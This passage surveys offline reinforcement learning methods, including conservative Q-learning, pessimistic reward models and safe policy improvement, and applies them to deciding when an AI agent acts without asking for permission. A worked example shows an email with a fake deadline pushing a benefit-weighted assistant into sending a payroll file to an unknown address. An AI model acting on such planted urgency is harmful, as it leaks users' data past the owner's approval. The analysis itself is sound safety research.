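The number α sets the strength of the first two terms, which cancel when the policy's choices exactly match those in the data. If an inflated score makes the policy choose an action more often, that action gets more weight in the first term, which lowers its score. In the variant that Kumar and colleagues tested most, the first term is a soft maximum over all actions, which lowers the highest scores most.

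For a problem small enough to fit in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the new score directly:

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose the data contain one action 99 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and a new policy chooses each half the time. The ratio for the common action is 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, so its score rises by about 0.5α. The ratio for the rare action is 0.5/0.01, or 50, so its score falls by 49α.

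The formula divides by zero for an action that never occurs in the data. The squared error doesn't depend on that action's score, so if the scores are stored in a table, the score would fall without limit. Kumar and colleagues suggest clipping the scores to a fixed range if necessary, and their proofs assume that every action occurs in the data at least sometimes. With a neural network, how far an unseen action's score falls depends on how the network generalises.

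### What the lower bounds promise

Without the second term, and with α large enough, the learned score of every action in a recorded situation is very probably no higher than its true value. This makes the scores very low. Adding the second term raises them, but the guarantee then covers only the policy's expected value, which is the average score of its actions weighted by how often it takes them. For a task with one step, the bound is

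$$\hat V(s)\le V(s)-\alpha\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}+\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

Here *V* is the true expected value, *V̂* is the learned one, *n*(*s*) is the number of times the situation *s* occurs in the data, and *C* depends on how noisy the data are and the desired confidence. The estimate is safely low if the middle term is larger than the last term, which is the sampling error. Four times as much data halves the α needed. If the policy barely differs from the recorded behaviour, the middle term is close to zero and the estimate can still be too high.

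With two actions and an even split, the sum is 24.25, so the policy's expected value drops by 24.25α, but the common action's score is still about 0.5α too high. This is a drawback for permissions because a permission check applies to one action at a time, and a bound on the average doesn't bound each action's score. A permission check would need the more pessimistic version.

The proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. Kumar and colleagues therefore compared estimated with actual returns on three hopping-robot datasets. CQL underestimated returns by 7 to 43 points, and the version without the second term underestimated them by 23 to 157. BEAR, the support-constrained algorithm from the year before, overestimated by 4 to 1,399 points. Taking the lowest estimate from 20 separate Q-networks gave errors of about 2,500 to 885,000 points.

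They also found that constraining a policy does not necessarily correct its scores. When BEAR learned from expert data, random actions came to score higher than the expert's, and performance eventually deteriorated.

### From new method to standard baseline

In 2020 CQL did about as well as the best older methods on data from a single policy and far better on several mixed datasets. These are some of its results on D4RL, where 100 is roughly an expert's score:

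| Task and data | Best older method | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, random and expert data | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Hopping robot, random and expert data | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Medium maze | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Large maze | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand with a pen, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Robot hand with a pen, demonstrations plus an imitator's data | 56.9 | 39.2 |

In both pen tasks the best older method was plain imitation.

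The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls CQL influential and gives 1 to 10 as a common range for α. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses CQL as a baseline, and *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) extends it with queries about which actions are preferable.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe CQL as highly sensitive to the penalty weight α and prone to scoring even actions that are common in the data too low. Their successor to CQL learns from whole recorded sequences instead of single steps. This moves its value estimates closer to those of the behaviour policy, so it needs only a weaker penalty. It consistently beat older single-step methods on the D4RL benchmark.

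Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often tuned their settings by running policies in the live environment, without documenting it. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't choose α that way, so rankings in this field need some caution.

### Too cautious when most data are poor

The table formula also shows why CQL may be too cautious. If a good action makes up a share *p* of the data, a policy that always takes it loses α(1/*p* − 1) from its score, which is α when the share is one half and 9α when it is one tenth. The penalty doesn't depend on the number of examples, so it is the same for ten good examples in a hundred as for 100,000 in a million.

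Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested CQL on million-step datasets that mixed random and expert data from two simulated robots. CQL performed worse as the random share rose from 50 to 90 per cent. But the amount of expert data also fell, from 500,000 steps to 100,000, so the worse performance could be due to excessive caution, too few good examples, or both.

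Zhang and colleagues proposed two fixes. One sorts the data into clusters and gives rare clusters more weight in training, with a stricter penalty on uncertain actions to offset the added risk. The other adds back part of the deduction, up to a chosen limit. With a limit of 10, the drop of 24.25α in the two-action example becomes 14.25α. Other researchers have estimated the behaviour policy or added further networks, but Kim and Oh point out that these methods introduce modelling errors and need more tuning and longer training.

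### Low estimates of approval

The equivalent for permissions is to score a proposed action by a low estimate of its chance of approval. Using conservative Q-learning (CQL) itself would be a mistake, because its penalty depends on how often the agent proposed an action.

Take the earlier assistant that proposed deletion eight times in ten and archiving twice in ten, and suppose the user allowed one deletion in ten and every move to the archive. Score an approval 1 and a refusal 0, and let *p* be the new policy's share of archiving. With α at 0.2, CQL's estimate of the policy's value is

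$$0.1+0.9p-1.25\,(p-0.2)^2$$

This is highest at *p* = 0.56, so the best policy by this measure still proposes deletion 44 per cent of the time, although the user refuses nine in ten deletions.

The deduction should instead depend on how many relevant answers the record contains. If *p̂* is the predicted chance of approval and *u* is the uncertainty of that prediction, the score is *p̂* − λ*u*, where λ sets the degree of caution. In the earlier example of 23 ways to get a document to an accountant, at least one of the 20 untried ways outscored the best familiar one in 97 per cent of cases. Deducting 0.3 (one standard deviation of the noise) from every untried way lowers this to 37 per cent, but the figure rises to 99 per cent if the assistant thinks of 200 untried ways. A deduction of 0.6 prevents any untried way from outscoring the best familiar one, because a probability can't exceed 1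 and so no untried way can score above 0.4.

Estimating *u* is the hard part. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that ordinary models of human judgment return one number with no principled measure of uncertainty. A prediction of 0.8 looks the same whether it is based on 30 similar requests or none. The researchers propose predicting a range of possible scores and combining them with a formula that can be set anywhere from the average to the worst case.

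### Evidence from language models

The closest experiments concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar answers. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that one reward model predicted preferences correctly 75.9 per cent of the time for answers within the support of its training data and 58.1 per cent for answers outside it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

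Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested pessimism on a summarising task. After training an ordinary reward model, they repeatedly drew 64 summaries, took the one with the highest score, and trained the reward model to score these winners lower relative to typical summaries. It also had to keep predicting the recorded preferences. They then trained a small language model on each reward model, with and without a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour (a density constraint). Another language model judged how often the results were better than human summaries:

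| Reward model | With the distance penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The starting model won 25.6 per cent of the time. Without the distance penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, and pessimism prevented this. The win rate with pessimism, 40.8 per cent, was hardly better than what the ordinary reward model achieved with the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that pessimism can replace a density constraint, but gives little sign that it works better.

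Pessimism can't make up for missing data. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved this for methods that choose among a language model's answers using an imperfect reward model. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the language model's own answers, and *C* a measure of how poorly those answers cover the ideal ones. In the worst case, every method falls short of the ideal by at least

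$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$$

If the model gives the ideal answer 1 per cent of the time, *C* is 100. With an error of 0.1, the loss can be at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's pessimistic method matches this limit up to a constant factor. By analogy, better scoring helps with approvals only up to a point, after which the assistant needs more answers from the user.

### When a benefit outweighs the penalty

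A pessimistic score is a *soft penalty*, because a large enough expected benefit can outweigh it. A *hard constraint* removes the action from the choice altogether. If *B* is the estimated benefit of an action, *u* its uncertainty and *c* a fixed limit, the two rules are

$$\text{soft: }\arg\max_a\,[B(a)-\lambda u(a)]\qquad\qquad\text{hard: }\arg\max_{a\,:\,u(a)\le c}B(a)$$

Suppose the assistant can ask the payroll manager to handle the accountant's request, a familiar action with a benefit of 2 and no penalty. It can also send the payroll file straight to an unfamiliar address, which has a penalty of 5. If it estimates the benefit of sending the file at 6, the net score is 1, so it asks the manager. If it then reads an email claiming that the tax deadline is tonight and raises its estimate to 8, the net score becomes 3 and it sends the file. The hard constraint would prevent it from sending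 the file, however high the estimate. This protection matters most when the estimate is wrong, and unusually high estimates for unfamiliar actions are often wrong.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran a test in which this seems to have happened. They subtracted a measure of unfamiliarity from a reward model's score and picked the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers. On school maths problems, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, where the reward model was badly wrong, accuracy with the combined score peaked at 18.5 per cent and fell to 11.0 as the number of answers grew. Choosing by familiarity alone gave 22.1 per cent at 512 answers. The penalty in the combined score was too small to offset the reward model's mistakes.

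A penalty can work like a hard constraint if it is larger than any possible benefit. Dai and colleagues give every unsupported step in an answer the lowest value the reward scale allows and leave the values of supported steps unchanged. They prove that the policy ends up taking only supported steps in the idealised version of their method. The method requires a known limit on rewards, but the estimated benefit of an office task has no obvious limit.

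For permissions, the simplest solution is to keep benefit out of the test. The assistant may act without asking only if the low estimate of approval passes a fixed threshold, and it uses benefit only to choose among the actions that pass. If an action fails the test but looks very useful, the assistant can explain the benefit when it asks the user. Applying the research to permissions is an argument by analogy, since the experiments scored written answers and robot movements, not tool calls. It also doesn't settle how broadly to describe a request.

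## Departing from trusted behaviour only where data suffice

Support constraints and pessimism both steer a policy away from actions with little data behind them, but neither settles what the policy should do instead. *Safe policy improvement* has an answer, which is to carry on as before. It starts from a *baseline policy*, an existing way of acting that people trust, and changes it only where there are enough data to justify the change. The new policy π must satisfy

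$$\Pr\left[\rho(\pi)\ge\rho(\pi_b)-\zeta\right]\ge1-\delta$$

Here ρ is a policy's expected total reward from the start of the task, π_b is the baseline (usually also the behaviour policy), ζ is the permitted loss and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. With ζ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, there must be at least a 95 per cent chance that the new policy is no more than 0.1 worse than the baseline. "Safe" means only this, so a safe improvement on a harmful baseline may do just as much harm.

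### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced the best-known method, SPIBB. For a task small enough to list every situation and action, it works as follows:

1. Count how often each situation-action pair occurs in the data.
2. Mark every pair whose count is below a threshold.
3. Build a model of the task from the data, using recorded frequencies as probabilities and average rewards as rewards.
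4. In each situation, give every marked action exactly the probability it has under the baseline.
5. Give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated Q-value.
6. Recalculate the Q-values for the new policy, and repeat from step 4 until nothing changes.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser variant, which may lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it. Imagine a program that reminds staff about overdue forms, with 100 recorded reminders and a threshold of 20:

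| Reminder | Times recorded | Estimated value | Baseline | Exact copy | Reduce only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 50 | 0.6 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Chat message | 30 | 0.8 | 30% | 80% | 95% |
| Calendar entry | 15 | 0.2 | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Phone call | 5 | 0.9 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Phone calls look best, but only five cases support this, so neither variant makes more of them. Calendar entries look bad, but 15 cases are too few to be sure, so the exact-copy variant keeps sending them. By the program's own estimates, the average value rises from 0.615 to 0.715 with exact copying and to 0.805 with the looser variant.

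Only the variant that copies the baseline's rare-action probabilities exactly has a proven guarantee. When the new policy takes rare actions as often as the baseline does, errors in the estimates for those actions largely cancel when one compares the two policies, and in a one-step task they cancel completely. The reduce-only variant loses this protection. If calendar entries work well but the 15 recorded ones happened to go badly, it has dropped a good action.

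Dropping rare actions nevertheless did better than copying the baseline exactly in most of the experiments, including in the worst runs. When a decent baseline rarely takes an action, the action tends to be poor, so dropping it usually helps. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy instead, rarity no longer indicated a poor action, and exact copying did slightly better.

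### Experiments with small thresholds

The first test was a grid of 25 squares on which the agent moves in its chosen direction only 75 per cent of the time. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times with fresh data and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1 per cent of runs. A learner that took the data at face value improved on the baseline on average, but some of its policies were catastrophic, even with large datasets, because one lucky outcome could make a rarely recorded action look good. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB stayed safe and came close to the best possible policy once it had plenty of data.

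A further experiment used randomly generated tasks with 50 situations and four actions. With a very good baseline and a threshold of 10, the SPIBB variants were the only methods that stayed safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs. With a bad baseline, the learner that took the data at face value did better than SPIBB, even in the worst runs, because copying the baseline held SPIBB back.

In a simulated helicopter task, no situation ever recurs exactly, so SPIBB used sums of similarities instead of counts. A recorded case adds at most 1 if the agent took the same action in a nearby situation, and nothing if it took a different action. Ordinary Q-learning with a neural network performed worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average performance at any count threshold from 1 upwards, and on its worst 10 per cent of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

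In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) compared pessimistic methods, which lower the scores of uncertain actions, with methods that restrict how far the policy may depart from a baseline. They ran both kinds 10,000 times on two small tasks. The pessimistic methods did better on average, but the restrictive methods did better in the worst 1 per cent of runs, especially when data were scarce. For permissions, the worst runs are the more relevant measure, because one bad deletion can matter more than a hundred successful ones.

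### How much data the guarantee needs

The thresholds in these experiments came from tuning. The theory requires far larger ones. To guarantee a loss of at most ζ, each pair on which the policy departs from the baseline must occur at least this many times:

$$N=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

|S| is the number of situations, |A| the number of actions, and V_max the largest total reward, positive or negative. The factor 2^|S| is there because the learner has to estimate the chance of every possible next situation.

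With ten situations, four actions, a V_max of 1, a permitted loss of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the logarithm is about 14.3. If γ is 0.9, the fraction in front of it is 320,000, so the policy needs about 4.6 million samples of each situation-action pair. For one-off decisions, where γ is 0, it needs about 46,000.

With a threshold of 10 and γ at 0.9, the guarantee permits a loss of up to about 68. Total reward in this example lies between −1 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 2, and every policy satisfies the guarantee. (The full theorem also subtracts the estimated improvement on the baseline, but that is at most 2.) The guarantee starts to rule out policies only at thresholds above about 11,400 samples per pair. The good results at thresholds of 10 and 20 are therefore evidence only about grids and simulated helicopters, and the theorem gives them no further support.

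Scholl and colleagues ran into the same difficulty on a task with 25 situations, in which a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. The baseline scored 29.5. SPIBB needed about two million samples of each pair of situation and action to guarantee a loss of no more than 8, so they left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees. For the methods they tested, the guaranteed minimum held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests that the bounds are looser than necessary.

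Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, tightened the bound by describing an action's outcome as a chain of yes-or-no questions: did it lead to the first situation, and if not, to the second, and so on? Two outcomes are easier to estimate than a hundred. This change is made only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs unchanged. The required count now grows with the logarithm of the number of situations instead of in proportion to it. In the example with ten situations, the count falls only from 4.6 to 4.0 million. With 100 situations and γ at 0.95, it falls from about 100 million to 21 million, and even their tightest bound stays above 10 million.

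All of these guarantees are for tasks small enough to list in a table. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) proved comparable results for neural networks when each update stays close to the current policy. But their method learns online, by trying actions out.

### Soft limits and a failed proof

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB freezes an action that has 19 records and frees one that has 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this cut-off with an error budget for each situation:

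$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\left|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\right|\le\epsilon$$

The error term *e* shrinks with the square root of the number of records for the pair. Shifting a percentage point of probability therefore uses ten times as much budget for an action with ten records as for one with a thousand. The soft version did better than SPIBB on average and in the worst runs, and Nadjahi and colleagues published a proof that it was safe.

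The proof does not hold. It assumes that uncertainty grows from one step to the next by a factor of less than 1/γ, which is about 1.11 when γ is 0.9. Scholl and colleagues found a simple counterexample. If an action leads to one of two situations with equal probability, each situation has about half as many records as the action, so its uncertainty is about 1.4 times as large. On randomly generated tasks with γ above 0.6, they never found a baseline and dataset for which the assumption held throughout.

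The flaw does not affect one-off decisions, because they have no next step. The repaired method requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every situation, judged by the average of the recorded returns. It is provably safe and performed almost as well as the original. A soft reduce-only version performed best of the whole family but has no such proof.

### When nobody knows the baseline exactly

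SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so it has to know them. If people produced the data, nobody can write these probabilities down. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimated them from the data instead, as the share of times each action occurred in each situation. They proved that this adds to the permitted loss at most

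$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of recorded runs of the whole task, R_max is the largest single reward, and the chance of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. In the example with ten situations and γ at 0.9, R_max is 0.1. Keeping the extra loss to 0.1 then takes about 27,000 runs if confidence may drop from 95 to 90 per cent. In experiments, an estimated baseline performed nearly as well as a known one.

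The estimate gives every action the same probability in a situation that never occurs in the data. That may be tolerable in a benchmark, but an office assistant should not pick an action at random in an unfamiliar situation.

### Asking as the baseline

For an agent with a permission prompt, the obvious baseline is to ask the person. The research above concerns grids, games and simulated machines, so it applies to permissions only by analogy, but this part of the analogy is good. The agent knows exactly how to ask, so it doesn't have to estimate the baseline, and asking also works in unforeseen situations.

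The alternative baseline, "do what the person approved before", is much worse. In the earlier example of deleting and archiving, the user would allow eight deletions and 20 moves to the archive out of 100 proposals. A baseline estimated from the allowed actions would delete files 29 per cent of the time without asking, although she refuses nine in ten proposed deletions. It would be generalising from eight deletions that she approved individually.

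When the baseline is to ask the person, an agent using SPIBB counts the person's answers for each kind of action and keeps asking while the count is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it acts without asking if the answers are favourable enough.

The threshold can also be far lower than 46,000. That figure allows for estimating where actions lead, which doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict a yes or a no. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a count for this simpler problem. If there are *k* kinds of action, the recorded share of approvals exceeds the true one by less than ζ for all of them, with probability at least 1 − δ, once each kind has

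$$n\ge\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{2\zeta^2}$$

answers. For four kinds, a margin of 0.1 and δ of 0.05, that is about 220. It assumes that the answers are independent and that the person's standards stay the same. Here is the office assistant's record again, with nine approvals in ten as the standard for acting:

| Kind of action | Answers | Share allowed | Threshold 10 | Threshold 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
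| Email to a colleague | 300 | 100% | act | act |
| Edit in a project folder | 60 | 97% | act | ask |
| File sent to an outside client | 30 | 80% | ask | ask |
| Deletion | 10 | 40% | ask | ask |

The threshold makes a difference for project edits but not for client files or deletions, because the user refused too many of those. With 60 answers, the margin is 0.19, so the true approval rate for project edits could be as low as 78 per cent. A threshold of 10 answers allows a margin as wide as 0.47, which is close to no guarantee.

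It no longer matters whether the payroll file is described as a file sent to an outsider or as payroll data, because the assistant would ask before sending it to the accountant in either case. But if a developer merged emails and client files into one class, "something sent to someone", that class would have 330 answers, 98 per cent of them approvals. It would pass both tests, and the assistant would send the payroll file without asking.

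Research on merging counts points to the same risk. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pooled the counts of pairs known to follow the same probabilities, such as moves on a slippery grid that share one chance of slipping. In two of their tasks this cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100. But a wrong estimate affected every pair in the pool, and the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem. The researchers knew which pairs shared probabilities, whereas a developer who pools approvals is guessing which requests the user regards as alike.

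*Policy Learning with Abstention* by Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) is the closest formal match to "act or ask". It concerns one-off decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, in which a policy may choose either option or leave the case to an expert or a trusted default. The learner uses half of its data to find the best-scoring policy and all others that score nearly as well. It abstains where these policies disagree, and uses the other half to choose the final policy.

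Sawarni and colleagues credit each abstention with the value of deciding by coin toss, plus a small bonus. They prove that, with the bonus, the policy's shortfall compared with the best policy that never abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. Without the bonus, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the shortfall about a hundredfold with the bonus and tenfold without it. The bonus is easy to justify for permissions, because a person who knows her own files decides much better than a coin toss. Approvals are also easier to learn from than treatments. A patient's record shows the result of only one option, but a user's "no" shows that running the action would have been wrong and holding it back was right.

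*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of fallback to language models, though for choosing answers rather than for permissions. Its rule sets how many answers to generate before keeping the highest-scoring one, and allows more than one only if a cautious estimate of the improvement is above zero. The guarantee that this does no harm holds exactly only in the limit of unlimited data.

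### What "no worse" means when people err and prompts cost time

Safe policy improvement compares a policy with the baseline, including the baseline's mistakes. If the user approves one harmful request in twenty because she is in a hurry, an assistant that lets through just as many counts as no worse than asking her. More data will not fix this, because a system that reproduces her mistakes exactly fully meets the standard.

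The system may even do more damage than she does. Her mistakes are scattered, and she may catch next time what she missed this time. But a system that has wrongly learned to allow a kind of file transfer will allow every transfer of that kind.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address unsafe baselines. Given a list of situations to avoid, they use the data to calculate the highest plausible probability that each action leads to one of them. If this probability is too high, a *shield* removes the action from both the baseline and the new policy, however often it occurs in the data. SPIBB then uses only the remaining actions. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1 per cent of runs with the shield beat the average run without it, at every dataset size.

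The method requires knowing in advance which situations are unsafe and which situations each action can lead to. A company can partly meet the first requirement. For example, it can state that payroll data must never reach an unapproved address, and block any action that might send it there even if the user clicks yes. The second requirement is harder to meet because nobody has a complete list of what a script might do.

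Asking takes the user's time, which raises a different problem. If prompts took no time and she always answered correctly, no policy could beat asking, so the assistant would never stop asking. It can improve on the baseline only by saving her time, so someone has to decide how many saved prompts are worth one unwanted action.

When both count towards a single average, the margin does not separately limit the loss from each. If each unwanted action counts as a loss of 1, a margin of 0.1 per request allows 40 unwanted actions over 400 requests like the recorded ones, and all ten deletions could be among them. It is safer to set a separate margin for each kind of action, with a much smaller one for actions that nobody can undo.

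Small margins require a lot of data. With four kinds of action and 95 per cent confidence overall, the assistant needs about 440 approvals in a row to show that the user would refuse fewer than one deletion in a hundred. It proposes ten deletions in every 400 requests, so collecting 440 answers would take some 17,600 requests, and the user has already refused six of the first ten deletions. The assistant will therefore have to keep asking about deletions.

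## Predicting a person's next permission decision

If the office assistant counted answers separately for each kind of action, it would need thousands of requests before it could stop asking about deletions. A predictor is meant to need fewer answers. It guesses the user's answer to a new request by comparing the details of the request with her earlier answers, and often with other people's. Researchers have tested this on phone permissions and, more recently, on the data that AI agents share.

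### Phone permissions

Phones ask the user the first time an app requests a certain kind of data. They then apply the answer to every later request of that kind from the same app, however the app uses the permission. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) proposed that phones prompt only when an access is likely to defy the user's expectations, and suggested that a classifier could identify those cases.

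Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, built such a classifier from the answers of 131 people who used a modified version of Android for at least 20 days. About once a day, the phone selected an access to sensitive data that had just happened and displayed a prompt asking the owner whether they would have allowed it. The answers had no effect on the phone. Participants answered no to 60 per cent of the 4,224 prompts.

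The classifier used the type of permission, the time of day, whether the app was visible, and how often the user had refused similar requests. The name of the app turned out not to help. About half of the participants (53 per cent) gave nearly the same answer to everything, and the rest varied their answers with the circumstances. The table gives the median accuracy for each group:

| Method | Prompts per user | Everyone | People who varied | People who did not |
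|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 25.0% | 44.1% | 6.0% |
| Reuse the first answer | about 12 | 84.6% | 64.5% | 93.3% |
| Classifier trained on other people | 0 | 66.6% | 56.2% | 86.4% |
| Classifier that also has the user's answers | 12 | 96.8% | about 80% | nearly 100% |

The 96.8 per cent figure is high in large part because it includes people who are easy to predict. For the others, the classifier was still wrong about one time in five after 12 prompts. Predictions for this group based on other people's answers were little better than chance.

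The classifier's confidence partly predicted its accuracy. In a version trained on a random selection of answers, 90 per cent of predictions were made with confidence, and 96.2 per cent of those were right, compared with 72 per cent of the rest. Asking the owner about the rest would still be a nuisance. The phones recorded a sensitive request about every six seconds, so the owner would see a prompt about once a minute unless each answer also applied to later requests.

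Wijesekera and colleagues also ran a version that learned from answers in the order they arrived. It scored 93.8 per cent on the last fifth of the data, which suggests that it can handle new requests over a few weeks. But agents ask for a much wider range of things than the study covered. The study included only ten permissions, and over half of the prompts concerned one of them, access to Wi-Fi information that can reveal a phone's location.

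### Combining one person's history with similar people's

Wu and colleagues surveyed 205 people in the United States to try to predict permissions for agents. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant. Each scenario paired a task, such as retrieving last year's tax details, with a tool and the data it requested. For each piece of data, participants chose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only this time, with the assistant to ask again next time. The survey had 65 questions in eight areas, including travel, health and finance, and each participant answered 20 about permissions. In five of these, the tool also requested data that the task did not need.

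One part of the predictor is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its prompt gives a single person's age group, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy, then lists their past decisions with the request, tool and type of data for each. The model predicts "allow" or "deny" for a new request and outputs a confidence level. It doesn't need retraining when a new type of data is introduced.

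The other part uses collaborative filtering, a technique that shops and streaming services use for recommendations. Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each type of data in its context. Most cells are empty, and the task is to fill them in. The algorithm gives each person *u* and each request *i* a list of numbers, **e**, and repeatedly averages these lists along the links between people and the requests they answered. People who answered alike end up with similar lists. The score for a new pair is the product

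$$\hat y_{ui}=\mathbf e_u\cdot\mathbf e_i$$

and the prediction is "allow" if the score exceeds a threshold. This part can't say anything about a type of data that nobody has answered about.

Wu and colleagues combine the two parts in the prompt. They write out the collaborative filter's most reliable predictions for the person in the same form as the person's own decisions, and give them to the language model as further examples. They use only predictions for which both error rates are below 5 per cent, which leaves 35 per cent of requests. Adding all the predictions made the results worse. The language model tended to follow the predicted examples even when they were wrong, so mistakes about similar people can lead it to misjudge what the person would decide.

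The test used only "always" and "never" answers from participants who had given them in at least five scenarios. That left 7,563 decisions from 181 people, 5,244 to share and 2,319 to refuse.

| | Similar people only | Own history only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| Share of unwanted requests granted | 16.7% | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| Share of wanted requests refused | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.8% |

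Combining the parts helped only slightly. The rates of unwanted requests vary by about two percentage points between test runs, so even the drop from 17.9 to 15.2 per cent is not very reliable.

An assistant that always shared the data would be right in 5,244 of 7,563 cases, or 69.3 per cent. The predictor scored 85.1 per cent, a clear gain of about 16 points. Comparing it with a coin toss would overstate the gain as 35 points. Repeating each participant's most common answer would be harder to beat, because many phone users answered nearly everything the same way.

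Without any of the user's past decisions, the predictor was 66.9 per cent accurate, slightly worse than always sharing. Accuracy alone doesn't show that it granted only 30.6 per cent of the unwanted requests, while always sharing grants all of them. Accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent with decisions from 1 to 4 queries, and to 85.1 per cent with the full history of 4 to 16 queries. A query can involve several pieces of data, so even the short histories may contain more than four decisions.

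The scoring also leaves out the cases where people wanted to keep control. When the data were necessary for the task, participants answered "always" 33.8 per cent of the time on average and "never" 10.7 per cent. In the remaining cases, they told the assistant to ask again next time. The assistant should ask about those requests however predictable the answer is, but a predictor that chooses between "allow" and "deny" doesn't have that option.

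### How many prompts an error is worth

A system that may ask does not have to decide everything. If it acts only when its confidence reaches a threshold *c*, its coverage is

$$\text{coverage}(c)=\frac{\text{requests with confidence of at least }c}{\text{all requests}}$$

and its accuracy is the share of those requests that it decides correctly. Raising *c* usually improves accuracy and lowers coverage. At a threshold of 0.91, the predictor built by Wu and colleagues was right 94.4 per cent of the time but decided only 25.9 per cent of requests.

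For 100 requests, the two settings work out as follows:

| Setting | Decided automatically | Left to the user | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 0 | 14.9 |
| Threshold of 0.91 | 25.9 | 74.1 | 1.5 |

Removing the threshold saves about 74 prompts and adds about 13.4 errors, or one error for every five or six prompts saved. Most people would probably answer six prompts to stop their bank details from going to the wrong company, but they might not do the same to stop an assistant from sharing their taste in films.

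The errors in this table include requests that the user wanted but the system refused. An assistant that asks by default doesn't need to refuse anything by itself. It can act when it predicts a yes and ask the user when it predicts a no. With the combined predictor and no threshold, it would act on about 64 requests in 100 and ask about the other 36. Between four and five of those 64, or about one in 14, would be false allows, meaning actions the user would have refused. That rate might be tolerable for film preferences but not for payroll files.

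At strict thresholds, the collaborative filter alone did better than the combination, with 95.8 per cent accuracy on 27.3 per cent of requests. The language model alone was 89.9 per cent accurate on 18.8 per cent of requests. So for common types of data, the most dependable decisions were based on what similar people had said. The language model is mainly useful for new types of data, but its stated confidence is hardest to check there, since it can be high even when a request is nothing like those in the record.

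### When approvals in one area mislead in another

Accuracy varied widely between people. Every prediction was correct for about one participant in eight, while accuracy averaged 69.7 per cent for the least predictable fifth, about the same as always predicting "share" achieves across the whole group.

One participant generally shared data about travel, health and the smart home, but tended to refuse requests about finance, shopping or social life. The predictor got 49 per cent of this person's decisions right, no better than a coin toss. Wu and colleagues suspect that it generalised across areas, so that many travel approvals in the history led it to predict approval for finance as well, and many refusals led it to predict refusals everywhere. When someone approves requests in half of the areas and refuses them in the other half, predictions have to be based on the area rather than the overall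 approval rate. The office assistant's 300 approved emails could mislead a predictor about the payroll file in the same way.

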